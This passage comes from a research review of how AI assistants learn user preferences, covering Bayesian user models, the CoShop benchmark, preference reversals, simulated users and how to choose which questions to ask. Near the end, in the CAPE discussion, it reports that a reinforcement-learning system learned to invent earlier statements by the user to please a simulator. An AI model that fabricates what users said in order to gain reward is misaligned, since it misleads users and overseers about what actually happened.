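When a person's choices and ratings disagree, it is unclear which flight the assistant should have recommended, so Qiu and colleagues scored the assistants against both. When the right answer was the flight the person picked, untrained models did well and their scores stayed level over the rounds. The other test used 100 new sets of flights and counted the flight implied by the person's ratings as correct. On that test, the untrained Gemma started ahead of the others but got worse over the rounds, and the Bayesian-taught Gemma finished best.

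In the flight task, the user names the better flight, but a deployed assistant usually learns only whether the user accepted its proposal. People often settle for an option that is good enough, so acceptance is weak evidence that the option was the best one. If a traveller always accepts their favourite flight and accepts a tolerable alternative 80% of the time, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the proposal was the favourite by only 1.25.

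### Features the user has never heard of

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) presents a benchmark that has neither the named features nor the short list. Its opening example is a novice buying hiking boots, who can state a size, a price and a colour but doesn't know that boots come in different widths, or that the depth of the lugs on the sole affects which terrain is safe. Asked about lug depth, the novice will say "I don't know" or guess. The probability of each reply hardly depends on what the novice would want after learning more, so the likelihood is nearly flat and the posterior barely changes.

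Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of feature. People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, when asked. They need to see examples before they know their preference about an *experience* feature. For a *credence* feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, they need an explanation.

The researchers checked this with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question directly, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help on at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds of help. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. The researchers counted any non-empty answer as a preference, so these figures may include answers from people who felt obliged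 to write something after getting help. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so a designer can't decide in advance which features users will find difficult.

Their user model, CoPref, represents a shopper by a target item and a set *S* of the features on which the shopper has formed a preference so far. The set grows after each message from the assistant:

$$S_{t+1}=S_t\cup\{\text{features that the message helped the user to judge}\}$$

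A question can add only search features. An example can add search and experience features, and an explanation can add search and credence features.

In the CoShop benchmark, each of these simulated shoppers has a target item in a catalogue of 26,637 to 39,050 clothes, films or books. The target is the last item that a real customer bought or rated highly. In the clothing catalogue, the average shopper starts with preferences on about 4 of the 37 features that apply to the target. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences formed by then, and the assistant succeeds if that item is the target.

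| Model | Success with clothes | Success with films | Success with books | Average share of preferences formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 23% |

The better models rarely failed because of catalogue search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the shopper form them. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with CoPref shoppers. It ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already made clear. None of the models volunteered technical explanations.

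Sometimes the assistant recommended the right item but the shopper failed to recognise it. With clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but shoppers picked it only 56% of the time. Some shoppers missed the target because reports left out or misdescribed features, and others because they had not yet formed the preference that would have separated it from the alternatives.

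When the researchers replaced the assistants' partial descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rose from 36% to 46%. Access to the customer's past ratings did not help, and GPT-4.1 mini averaged only 24% with it.

These scores depend on some rough modelling. Saracay and colleagues infer which features a shopper finds difficult from how often the real customer bought items with those features, and the results can be odd. For example, a book's author counts as a credence feature for all 100 test readers, although people can favour a novelist without a technical explanation. A language model also detects which features each message mentions, and it was right about only 74% of questions. The five assistants have newer successors, which may talk to shoppers differently.

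Like the flight task, CoPref fixes the shopper's preferences before the conversation begins. The target item determines what the shopper will prefer on every feature, and the conversation affects only which of these preferences the shopper becomes aware of. Once formed, a preference never changes, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

### Preferences that depend on how you ask

People's preferences can depend on how they are asked about them. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews experiments in which people ranked the same options differently when asked in two equivalent ways. He concludes that people often construct a preference while answering. Simon and colleagues (2008) similarly describe people as often unsure of their preferences and prone to change them while deciding.

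The best-known case is the preference reversal. In 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. This was a typical pair of bets:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

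Each gambler first chose one of the two bets and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% asked a higher price for the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% asked a higher price for the long shot.

No fixed utility function can produce this pattern without errors. A person's selling price for a bet is the sum of money that has the same utility as the bet, so if the safe bet has the higher utility, it must also have the higher price. An assistant that learned only from choices would conclude that about half of these gamblers preferred the long shot, while one that learned only from prices would conclude that nearly all of them did.

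Slovic attributes much of preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, to compatibility between the question and the options' dimensions. Asking people to price a bet draws their attention to the amounts of money it could win. When experimenters replaced the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. Given a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% of people took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

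A booking assistant could estimate how much a traveller values a nonstop flight by asking "How much extra would you pay for a nonstop flight?" or "Which of these two flights would you take?" By Slovic's account, the traveller would probably give fares more weight when answering the first question than when answering the second, so the two questions could produce different estimates.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a 1979 study to discredit preference reversals, but the reversals persisted even with controls for 13 possible flaws in the earlier work. Later experiments eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Travel booking involves some repetition but rarely such penalties.

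Wording matters most when options are close or unfamiliar, which is also when a user is most likely to want an assistant's help. The casino bets, for example, had the same average result, so gamblers had no easy reason to favour either one. But a traveller who can't stand connections will probably show that preference under any wording.

### Preferences that depend on the other options

The list of options can change a preference in the same way. Suppose a traveller choosing between a $200 flight with a stop and a $350 nonstop would take each half the time. The website adds a second nonstop at almost the same hour for $420. Hardly anyone would buy the $420 ticket, but it makes the $350 nonstop look like a good deal, and the traveller now picks that one 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but consumer researchers have documented the pattern, which they call the attraction effect.

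A softmax rule with fixed utilities cannot reproduce the rise in nonstop bookings when a $420 ticket is added to the list. A new option adds a term to the formula's denominator, so the probability of every existing option can only fall. An assistant using this rule would explain the extra bookings by raising its estimate of the traveller's weight on nonstop flights, and would then expect the traveller to favour them on websites that show no $420 ticket. The three options in the flight task appear at random, but an assistant that draws up its own shortlist has to consider how the other entries will affect the choice it learns from.

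### Options that a person cannot rank

Asking someone which of two options they prefer may not produce an answer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people sometimes have no preference between two options but are not indifferent between them. They call this a preferential gap. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

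A small improvement shows the difference between a gap in someone's preferences and indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two similar flights should take the first if it becomes $20 cheaper. Someone who can't decide between visiting an ageing parent and going on a long-planned trip with friends will probably still be unable to decide if the trip becomes $20 cheaper. A utility function can't represent this, because if the two plans have equal utility, any improvement to one makes it the preferred plan.

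*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews researchers' reasons for modelling preferences as incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies as evidence that incomplete preferences occur.

A posterior split evenly between "prefers the visit" and "prefers the trip" describes an assistant that doesn't know which plan the user prefers, not a gap in the user's preferences. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) makes the same distinction between an observer who has too little data about complete preferences and a person whose preferences are incomplete. More evidence will eventually resolve the observer's uncertainty, but a person with a gap may keep picking each plan half the time. A softmax model fitted to those choices will represent them as indifference and wrongly predict that a small discount would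 make the user favour the discounted plan.

### The case against treating preferences as basic

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use these points in a broader argument about what assistants should learn. Their first objection, a familiar one, is that softmax treats systematic departures from the best choice as random. They add two more such departures, framing effects and people's tendency to dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

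They would explain such departures by *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A model built on this idea would give more weight to a choice made after long thought than to a hasty one. They suggest that adding this assumption about how people think may also get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result about separating preferences from mistakes, without contradicting it.

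The second, more fundamental objection is that a preference is the output of a process that starts from reasons and values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide this process into three stages. A person *evaluates* the options separately on each value that matters to them, *commensurates* the values by weighing them against each other as far as possible, and then *decides*. Commensuration depends on the situation and sometimes fails, which leaves a gap in the person's preferences. For example, a traveller may care about cost, comfort and arriving on time both when flying to a funeral and when flying to a beach, but weigh them differently for each trip. A model that learned only from the traveller's beach holidays would recommend the wrong flight to the funeral.

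For much of what an assistant does, this process is close to the weighted sum, with features serving as the evaluations and weights putting them on a common scale. In this account, however, the weights can change with the situation, some comparisons have no result, and an evaluation may be more complicated than measuring a feature. For example, judging whether an answer was helpful requires estimating what the person was trying to do.

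Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that scalar rewards can be adequate in narrow situations without sharp dilemmas, and they give travel planning as an example, so they expect a utility function to work for the flight task. Their criticism applies to a general assistant that uses a person's weights from booking flights to help them choose a career. For that assistant, they would replace the goal of satisfying the user's preferences with standards for what a good assistant does. They don't test this proposal, and the assistant would still need to estimate what the user wants on a given trip.

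### How a Bayesian user model can respond

Most of these problems come from a particular likelihood or a particular space of preferences, and a designer can change both. The simplest change is to allow for error. *Preference Construction* (2025) describes a Bayesian method that asks people to compare pairs of options and keeps some probability on every preference model, including those that contradict some of the answers. A biased answer then can't permanently exclude the model that describes the person. But this protects only against errors that more evidence will outweigh. If every question asks for a price, the answers are biased in the same direction each time, and the posterior concentrates on the wrong model.

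Context-dependent weights address part of that problem. A designer can write the weights in context *c* as

$$\theta_c=\theta+\delta_c$$

where θ holds what is stable about the person and δ_c (delta) is an adjustment for the context, with a prior centred on zero. Take a single weight and give θ a variance of 1. If δ_c has a variance of 0.25, the weights in two contexts have a correlation of 0.8, so most of what the assistant learns from holidays carries over to work trips. If the variance is 4, the correlation falls to 0.2 and the assistant has to learn almost from the beginning in each context.

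The context can include how the assistant asked a question, or the other options on the list. With data from many people, a program could learn that questions about money inflate the weight on fares, and correct for it. It could learn the size of an attraction effect in the same way. But each added context needs its own evidence, and one person provides little data.

A model can learn that a gambler's prices and choices imply different weights and estimate how far apart they are. To correct for the difference, the designer or the user has to decide which weights should guide the assistant. The research describes people as "overpricing" the long shot, but Slovic warns that this label doesn't imply that choice reveals the true preference and that only the price is biased.

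Other methods represent incomplete preferences directly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person with two utility functions and puts a Gaussian-process prior on both. The person prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on both functions. If each option scores higher on one function, the person keeps both options. In the paper's example, an option with utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 beats one with 7.25 and 1.79. Compared with an option at 9.10 and 8.88, it is better on the first function and worse on the second, so the person cannot rank them. The posterior covers possible pairs of functions, so the assistant can be sure that the person cannot rank two options, or unsure whether they can.

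This method needs users who can answer "I'd keep both", and a booking record contains no such answers. It also recovers the two functions only up to an order-preserving rescaling, so the assistant can't simply average them to choose a flight. The assistant can discard options that score worse than another option on both functions and show the user the rest.

A different approach uses repeated choices. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) models people who can distinguish two options only when they are far enough apart in an underlying ranking. Someone with a threshold of three can distinguish their first option from their fourth, but not from their second. The paper shows that, with data from several occasions, an analyst can generally also recover how such people choose among options they cannot distinguish. An assistant could use this method only if the same person faced similar choices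 repeatedly.

*Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) computes a posterior distribution over complete rankings from partial rankings and pairwise comparisons, which is useful when a user has rated only a few films. The method assumes that a complete ranking exists and infers the missing parts. If a person's preferences didn't rank some of the options, it would still produce a complete ranking, which that person doesn't have.

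### Can simulated users stand in for people?

One advantage of simulated users over volunteers is that the researcher knows their preferences exactly. But a test with simulated users includes only the difficulties that someone has programmed into them. For example, the 624 travellers in the flight task never contradict themselves, and CoPref shoppers never change their minds.

Many newer tests use a language model to play the user, which adds realistic conversation and a new source of error. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. Both groups used the same customer-service assistant on 165 airline and shop tasks. The researchers combined four measures of conversational behaviour, one of how often the assistant succeeded and one of how users rated it into an index from 0 to 100.

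For each behaviour, the score depends on how often it appears in the simulated conversations (*M*) and in the human ones (*H*):

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

If people expressed uncertainty in 20% of their messages and a simulator did so in 5% of its messages, the score would be 40. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The gap was widest for communication style, where people scored 87.4 and the best of the main simulators scored 60.8.

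The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and quietly changed course when the assistant made an error, whereas people would push back. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with simulators than with people. The simulators also rated the assistant more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's overall rating by 18% of the scale. The benchmark's automatic check of task success was largely unrelated to how people judged the quality of the conversation.

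More capable language models are not reliably better at simulating users, and training models specifically for the role hasn't solved the problem. The four simulators fine-tuned to behave like users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on Zhou and colleagues' index. But the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which simulators trained on real conversations exposed weaknesses in assistants that more cooperative simulators had hidden. It also reports that simulators imitate some demographic groups and dialects less faithfully than others, so tests may overlook the users an assistant serves worst.

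The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks, and took first steps towards closing it by combining simulators with complementary strengths. Simulator errors can also carry over into assistants, because developers now train them on simulated conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers consistently use role-playing language models to simulate users for this training, and claims to be the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's work with people.

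Even the human participants are an imperfect standard for preferences. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people played customers whose goals and constraints came from written instructions, so their conversations show how people talk when they have been told what to want. A person deciding on their own holiday may be vaguer and less consistent than either the simulators or these participants.

In the flight experiments, some results changed when people's real preferences replaced simulated ones. Bayesian teaching worked better than training on correct answers with both kinds of user. Its large advantage over untrained models shrank with people, and may have vanished in some model families. The exact Bayesian Assistant did better than the models it had taught when users were simulated, but worse when they were real. A researcher who had tested only simulated users would have picked the better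 training method, but would also have deployed the Bayesian Assistant instead of those models.

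## Choosing which question to ask

Because every question takes some of the user's time, an assistant needs a way to compare questions with each other and with asking nothing. Designers mostly use information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the user, or the expected value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the assistant's decision.

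### What an answer is worth

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

$$H(\theta)=-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\log_2 P(\theta)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when two users are equally likely and 0 when the assistant is certain. The information gain of a question *q* is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer *r*:

$$IG(q)=H(\theta)-\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,H(\theta\mid r)$$

The expected value of information compares the best decision after the answer with the best decision now:

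$$EVOI(q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,\max_d EU(d\mid r)\;-\;\max_d EU(d)$$

EU(*d*) is the expected utility of option *d* under the current posterior, and EU(*d* | *r*) is its expected utility after the answer *r*. A question is worth asking on its own if its EVOI is greater than the utility lost by asking it.

In the earlier example, user A cares more about price and user B more about duration. Each has a right flight with utility −0.6 and a wrong one with utility −0.9. If the assistant thinks A and B equally likely and books now, its expected utility is −0.75 whichever flight it picks. If it first asks, "Do you care more about price or about duration?", the traveller answers correctly 80% of the time, and it books the flight that fits the answer, its expected utility is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × (−0.9) = −0.66. The answer raises expected utility by 0.09, so the assistant should ask only if being asked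 lowers the traveller's utility by less than that.

Converting 0.09 to money makes its size easier to judge. If the price scale from 0 to 1 covers a range of $500, then 0.09 is worth $45 to user A, whose weight on price is −1, and $90 to user B, whose weight is −0.5. Few travellers would pay that much to avoid one short question.

The two measures can rank questions very differently:

| Question | Information gain | EVOI |
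|---|---|---|
| Price or duration, 80% of answers correct | 0.28 bits | 0.09 |
| Price or duration, all answers correct | 1 bit | 0.15 |
| Morning or evening, all answers correct, but both flights leave together | 1 bit | 0 |
| Price or duration, 80% of answers correct, but B is already 85% likely | 0.15 bits | 0 |

In the third row, the assistant has no idea whether the traveller prefers mornings or evenings, so it would learn a lot by asking. But both flights leave at the same time, so it would book the same flight whatever the answer. In the fourth row, an answer that points to A lowers the probability of B from 85% to 59%, and the assistant still books B's flight.

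The stakes also affect how much a question is worth, but not how much information it provides. If all the utilities were ten times as large, the question in the first row would be worth 0.9 and would still provide 0.28 bits.

Information gain has practical advantages, though. The assistant can calculate it without knowing which flights are available or how much a wrong booking matters. An answer about mornings could also be useful next month, but this version of EVOI includes only its value for today's booking.

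### Planning several questions at once

The question in the fourth row has no value alone, so a program that evaluates one question at a time would never ask it, but it can be worth asking as part of a plan. Suppose the assistant can ask a second, equally reliable question whose errors are independent of the first's. It needs the second question only if the first answer points to A, which happens 29% of the time. If both answers point to A, the probability of B falls to 26% and the assistant switches flights. This plan raises expected utility by about 0.019 and takes 1.29 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if asking each question reduces utility by less than about 0.014.

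Boutilier avoids this problem by treating the whole interview as one partially observable decision process, in which questions reveal the user's utility function but don't change it. At each step the program either asks a question or makes its final decision. The value of having the beliefs *P* is

$$V(P)=\max\Big\{\max_d EU(d,P),\;\; \max_q\Big[-c(q)+\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,V(P_r)\Big]\Big\}$$

where *c*(*q*) is the cost of the question and *P_r* is the posterior after the answer *r*. (Boutilier also discounts later rewards, which this version leaves out.) *V* appears on both sides, so the value of asking now includes the value of the best questions to ask afterwards.

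His example has seven outcomes. Six form a circle, and the user loves two neighbouring ones, but the program doesn't know which two. Those two have a utility of about 0.95, and the other four about 0.05. The program can choose any neighbouring pair, which gives an equal chance of each outcome in the pair, or the seventh outcome, which is safe and has a utility of about 0.75.

Before the program asks anything, a gamble on one of the pairs is worth 0.35, so it should choose the safe option, which is worth 0.75. If it learns that the user loves outcome 2, the other favourite is either 1 or 3, and the better gamble is still worth only 0.725. No single answer changes the decision, so a program that follows the one-step rule asks nothing. But two or three correct answers identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95, while Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question subtracts at most 0.06. A program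 that used information gain would still ask a question here, because asking whether the user loves outcome 2 provides 0.92 bits. However, it would need a separate rule for when to stop.

Computing *V* exactly is intractable. There are infinitely many utility functions and even more possible beliefs about them, and *V* has no convenient formula. There are also infinitely many questions, because a standard gamble can use any probability. Even small finite versions of the problem grow quickly. With 15 possible questions and five possible answers to each, looking one question ahead means considering 75 cases, and looking five ahead means about 1.1 billion sequences of questions and answers.

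Boutilier's solution is to train a function in advance to approximate the value of each question. Training took more than three hours on a 2002 computer for a problem with four outcomes, and the program could then choose a question in hundredths of a second. However, the approximation was rough, and the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

Most systems therefore look only one question ahead, as Chajewska and colleagues' program does. Even this can be slow because, as *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) notes, a program has to evaluate the information gain for every candidate question and every possible answer. The flight task has 3,993 possible flights, which form almost 8 million pairs, so checking every pair against all 624 users would take about 5 billion calculations. A program can save time by scoring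 only a sample of the questions, or by tracking a sample of possible users instead of the full posterior.

### Comparisons that halve the possibilities

A simpler rule is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict, so that either answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Oh and colleagues use this idea to learn a user's weights on the attributes of a response. Their method, AMPLe, shows the user two responses and asks which is better. It picks the pair for which the less likely answer has the highest probability:

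$$q^{*}=\arg\max_q \min_r P(r\mid q)$$

The best possible pair gives each answer a probability of 50%.

After each answer, AMPLe multiplies the probability of all weights that agree with the answer by 1 − ε and the probability of the others by ε, much like the likelihood for error-prone travellers in the previous section. If it discarded half of the possibilities each time instead, one wrong answer would eliminate the user's true weights for good. With ε = 0.2, a wrong answer shifts the odds against the true weights by a factor of 4, and a later correct answer can shift them back.

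Oh and colleagues chose this rule over softmax because softmax can bias the estimate towards users who care about only one attribute. Extreme weights tend to score the chosen option further above the others, so they can fit best when the user chooses more reliably than the assumed β implies. They prove that the estimate may never reach the true weights with a softmax update and random questions. They also prove that it does reach them with their own update and method of choosing questions, but they don't establish how quickly.

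They tested the two parts of the method separately on simulated users, and compared responses written for the weights that each version had learned.

| Opponent | Share of comparisons that AMPLe won |
|---|---|
| Random questions, AMPLe's update | 76% |
| AMPLe's questions, softmax update | 84% |
| Random questions, softmax update | 82% |

Random questions with AMPLe's update also beat AMPLe's questions with the softmax update 61% of the time. In this test, how the program interpreted the answers mattered more than which questions it asked.

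With four attributes, which leave three numbers to learn, the estimate took up to 20 comparisons to settle if the user made no mistakes and up to 40 if they made some. That is a lot of comparisons for a real person to make. The method also assumes that preferences stay the same in every context.

Halving also doesn't distinguish between questions whose answers are hard to predict because the assistant doesn't know the user and those whose two options are so similar that the user could choose either. Only the first kind is informative. AMPLe's update treats both kinds alike because it assumes the same error rate for every pair, even though Oh and colleagues note that people make more mistakes when responses are similar. A softmax likelihood combined with information gain would give a near-identical pair a score close to zero.

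### Learning from other people's profiles

The system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, which its developers call CAPE, chooses its questions using the correlations it has learned from other users' profiles. It summarises each user by a hidden vector *z*, a short list of numbers from which it can predict the user's preference on every criterion. After each answer *v* about a criterion *c*, it updates its beliefs about *z*:

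$$P(z\mid \text{all answers})\propto P(v\mid c,z)\,P(z\mid \text{earlier answers})$$

An answer about one criterion changes the estimate of *z*, and so changes the predictions for all the others.

The version in the main experiments is simpler. It builds *z* directly from the answers so far and uses Bayesian linear regression to predict each remaining criterion, along with a variance for the prediction. Its information gain is the total amount by which the answer should reduce the variance of the other predictions:

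$$\text{gain}(c)=\sum_{c'\neq c}\Big(\text{Var}[v_{c'}]-\mathbb{E}_v\,\text{Var}[v_{c'}\mid v_c=v]\Big)$$

Suppose all preferences are jointly normal, each with a variance of 1. In the earlier example of two weights with a correlation of 0.8, learning one reduced the variance of the other from 1 to 0.36, a gain of 0.64. A criterion with this correlation to three others would score 1.92. One with a correlation of 0.3 to ten others would score 0.9, so the program would ask about the first criterion. The researchers also tried asking about whichever criterion had the most uncertain answer, and for each set of tasks they used the rule that did better on validation data.

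The tests covered medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense. For each task, CAPE started with the 15 most relevant criteria and asked about five. Users cared about two to four of the 15 on average. GPT-4.1 then wrote a response for the predicted profile and judged how well responses matched the user's true profile. A generic response scores 0% and a response written from the true profile scores 100%.

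| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with instructions to ask good questions | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% | 25% |
| CollabLLM, trained for interactive conversation | 20% | 26% | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained by reinforcement learning | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% | 68.5% |
| Population average, no questions | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% | 75.5% |
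| CAPE | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% | 80.8% |

CAPE, with roughly 12,000 parameters, beat reinforcement learning, with 8 billion, by about 12 points. Using the population average without asking any questions beat reinforcement learning by seven points, so CAPE's questions account for only about five of the 12 points.

The researchers argue that reinforcement learning has a harder problem to solve than CAPE. It receives one score after five questions, which doesn't show which of them helped, and with 20 criteria there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions. CAPE learns from profiles that give the preference on each criterion directly. The explanation is convincing, but the experiment included only one reinforcement-learning setup, on a fairly small model.

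The trained Llama also made little use of what users told it. When two users with identical histories answered the current question differently, CAPE asked them different follow-up questions in 39% to 62% of cases, depending on the tasks, and the trained Llama did so in 0% to 28%. On mathematics, the trained Llama asked every user the same five questions.

In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work. Both systems begin by asking about conversational tone, which one user strongly wants and the other strongly dislikes. CAPE next asks the first user about humour and the second about formal definitions, and finds all three of each user's preferences. The trained Llama asks both users about academic citations, which neither cares about, and finds one preference of the first user and none of the second.

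However, frequently changing the question isn't enough. On mathematics, CollabLLM adapted its questions more often than CAPE (44% of the time against 39%) but scored only 26%. It switched between generic topics, such as the user's background, and never asked about the criteria that mattered.

Two ablations each removed one part of CAPE. Without the learned correlations, the questions achieved almost nothing. With the correlations but random questions, five answers closed 21% of the gap left by the population average, compared with 24% when CAPE chose the questions. Six random questions did as well as five chosen ones. As in the tests of AMPLe, the choice of questions mattered less than the model used to interpret the answers.

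The simulated users gave short answers and said they had no strong preference about anything outside their profiles. The profiles that CAPE learned from came from the same simulated population. If a language model playing a doctor or a student combines preferences more predictably than real doctors and students do, the correlations will be less useful with people. When the reinforcement-learning system was trained with a more talkative simulator, it learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulator accepted them.

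CAPE also has no notion of cost. It asks five questions even if the user's preferences are clear after two.

### Whether to ask or to act

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, let the assistant decide when to stop. The designer supplies the utilities, meaning how good each action would be for each possible user, and a language model estimates the probabilities in the EVOI formula:

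1. The model lists a probability for each thing the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, which must be yes/no or multiple choice, it estimates how likely each answer would be from each possible user.
3. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
4. A program calculates the EVOI of each question and subtracts a fixed cost.
5. The assistant asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

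The researchers compared this with asking a fixed number of questions, with telling the model to ask when it needs to, and with asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping with deliberately vague requests.

In one guessing game, the assistant had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct answer was worth 1. In the other, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, and a correct answer was worth 10. The penalty per question was the same in both games. In the disease game, the assistant using the EVOI method kept asking questions for several rounds after the one using a confidence threshold had stopped. A fixed threshold, such as 90%, doesn't account for how much more a correct diagnosis is worth.

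Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives separately for each one. This table shows the scores on the two guessing games together, using Gemini:

| Cost per question | EVOI method | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
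| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

In the last row, the best alternative was to ask nothing. A program with accurate probabilities should never do worse than that on average, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. Unless the negative score was bad luck, the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help. The researchers found that its probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. Errors like this do the most damage when the penalty is large, which is also when an assistant most needs to know whether to ask.

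The method is called parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold, but somebody still has to decide how burdensome a question is and how bad each mistake would be. These numbers are easier to discuss with a user than a confidence threshold. The experiments used a fixed set of questions, so they test how well the method decides when to ask, but not whether a language model can think of good questions.

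### What questions cost the user

*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) notes that elicitation takes time, effort and sometimes money, and that it places a mental burden on the person answering. Most models reduce all this to one number per question. Dong and colleagues use the same number for every question, so their model treats the tenth as no more burdensome than the first. They call this a reasonable first approximation and leave improvements to later research with users.

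Tiredness also makes answers less reliable, as it did in the prenatal-testing interviews. If the traveller's reliability falls from 80% to 60%, the value of the question about price and duration falls from 0.09 to 0.03. A program that increases the penalty for later questions but keeps the same likelihood ignores this loss of reliability. The question's value also falls, from 0.09 to 0.045, if the traveller ignores it half the time, although reading it still takes some effort.

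The number of options in a question involves a similar trade-off. A choice among four options provides up to 2 bits of information, twice as much as a choice between two. But *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* warns that people faced with many alternatives may decline to answer or give answers that don't reflect their preferences. It therefore favours showing only a few at a time.

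Answering a question can reduce the user's privacy as well as take effort. An assistant that chooses questions only to reduce its uncertainty has reason to ask about health, religion or money. The model in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts the user's effort for every question, including those they refuse to answer, but counts a loss of privacy only when they reveal something.

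An assistant can use some answers more than once, which affects whether a question is worth asking. Suppose asking about a traveller's preferred seat lowers utility by 0.15, and knowing the answer raises it by 0.05 for each flight booked. Asking causes a net loss of 0.10 on any one booking, so an assistant that considers only the current task will never ask, however often the person flies. Over four bookings, however, the answer adds 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 lost by asking.

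Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated users with 27 attributes each, who needed help with tasks such as travel, dining and scheduling. The table shows the average total utility over ten tasks, after subtracting penalties for asking questions.

| What the assistant asks | Net utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.29 |
| Everything it doesn't know | 4.92 |
| Whatever a language model considers most worth knowing | 5.63 |
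| Questions that pay off in the current task | 6.66 |
| Questions that should pay off over future tasks | 6.76 |
| For comparison: the best questions, with the answers and future tasks known in advance | 7.06 |

Asking everything took about 13 questions per user. It produced the best results before the researchers subtracted penalties for asking, but the worst afterwards. This ranking depends on the penalties they chose. If both were 40% as large, asking everything would beat asking nothing. Asking the questions the language model ranked highest also left users worse off than asking nothing, so an assistant that asks whatever seems important may annoy people for little benefit.

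Counting future tasks helped only slightly on average, and the difference of 0.09 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But among users with at least one preference like the one about seats, it raised net utility by 0.26, which was significant. Over 20 tasks, such preferences made up about a third of the missing preferences that were worth asking about and within the assistant's budget. The assistant that considered only the current task learned 5% of them, and the one that looked ahead learned 80%.

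Even so, asking about 80% of these preferences was probably too much. The program that knew the future asked about only 45%, and it never asked about a preference before the first task that could use it. An assistant can therefore wait until someone books a flight to ask where they like to sit, as long as it also takes their later flights into account.

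## Finding out which dimensions matter to a user

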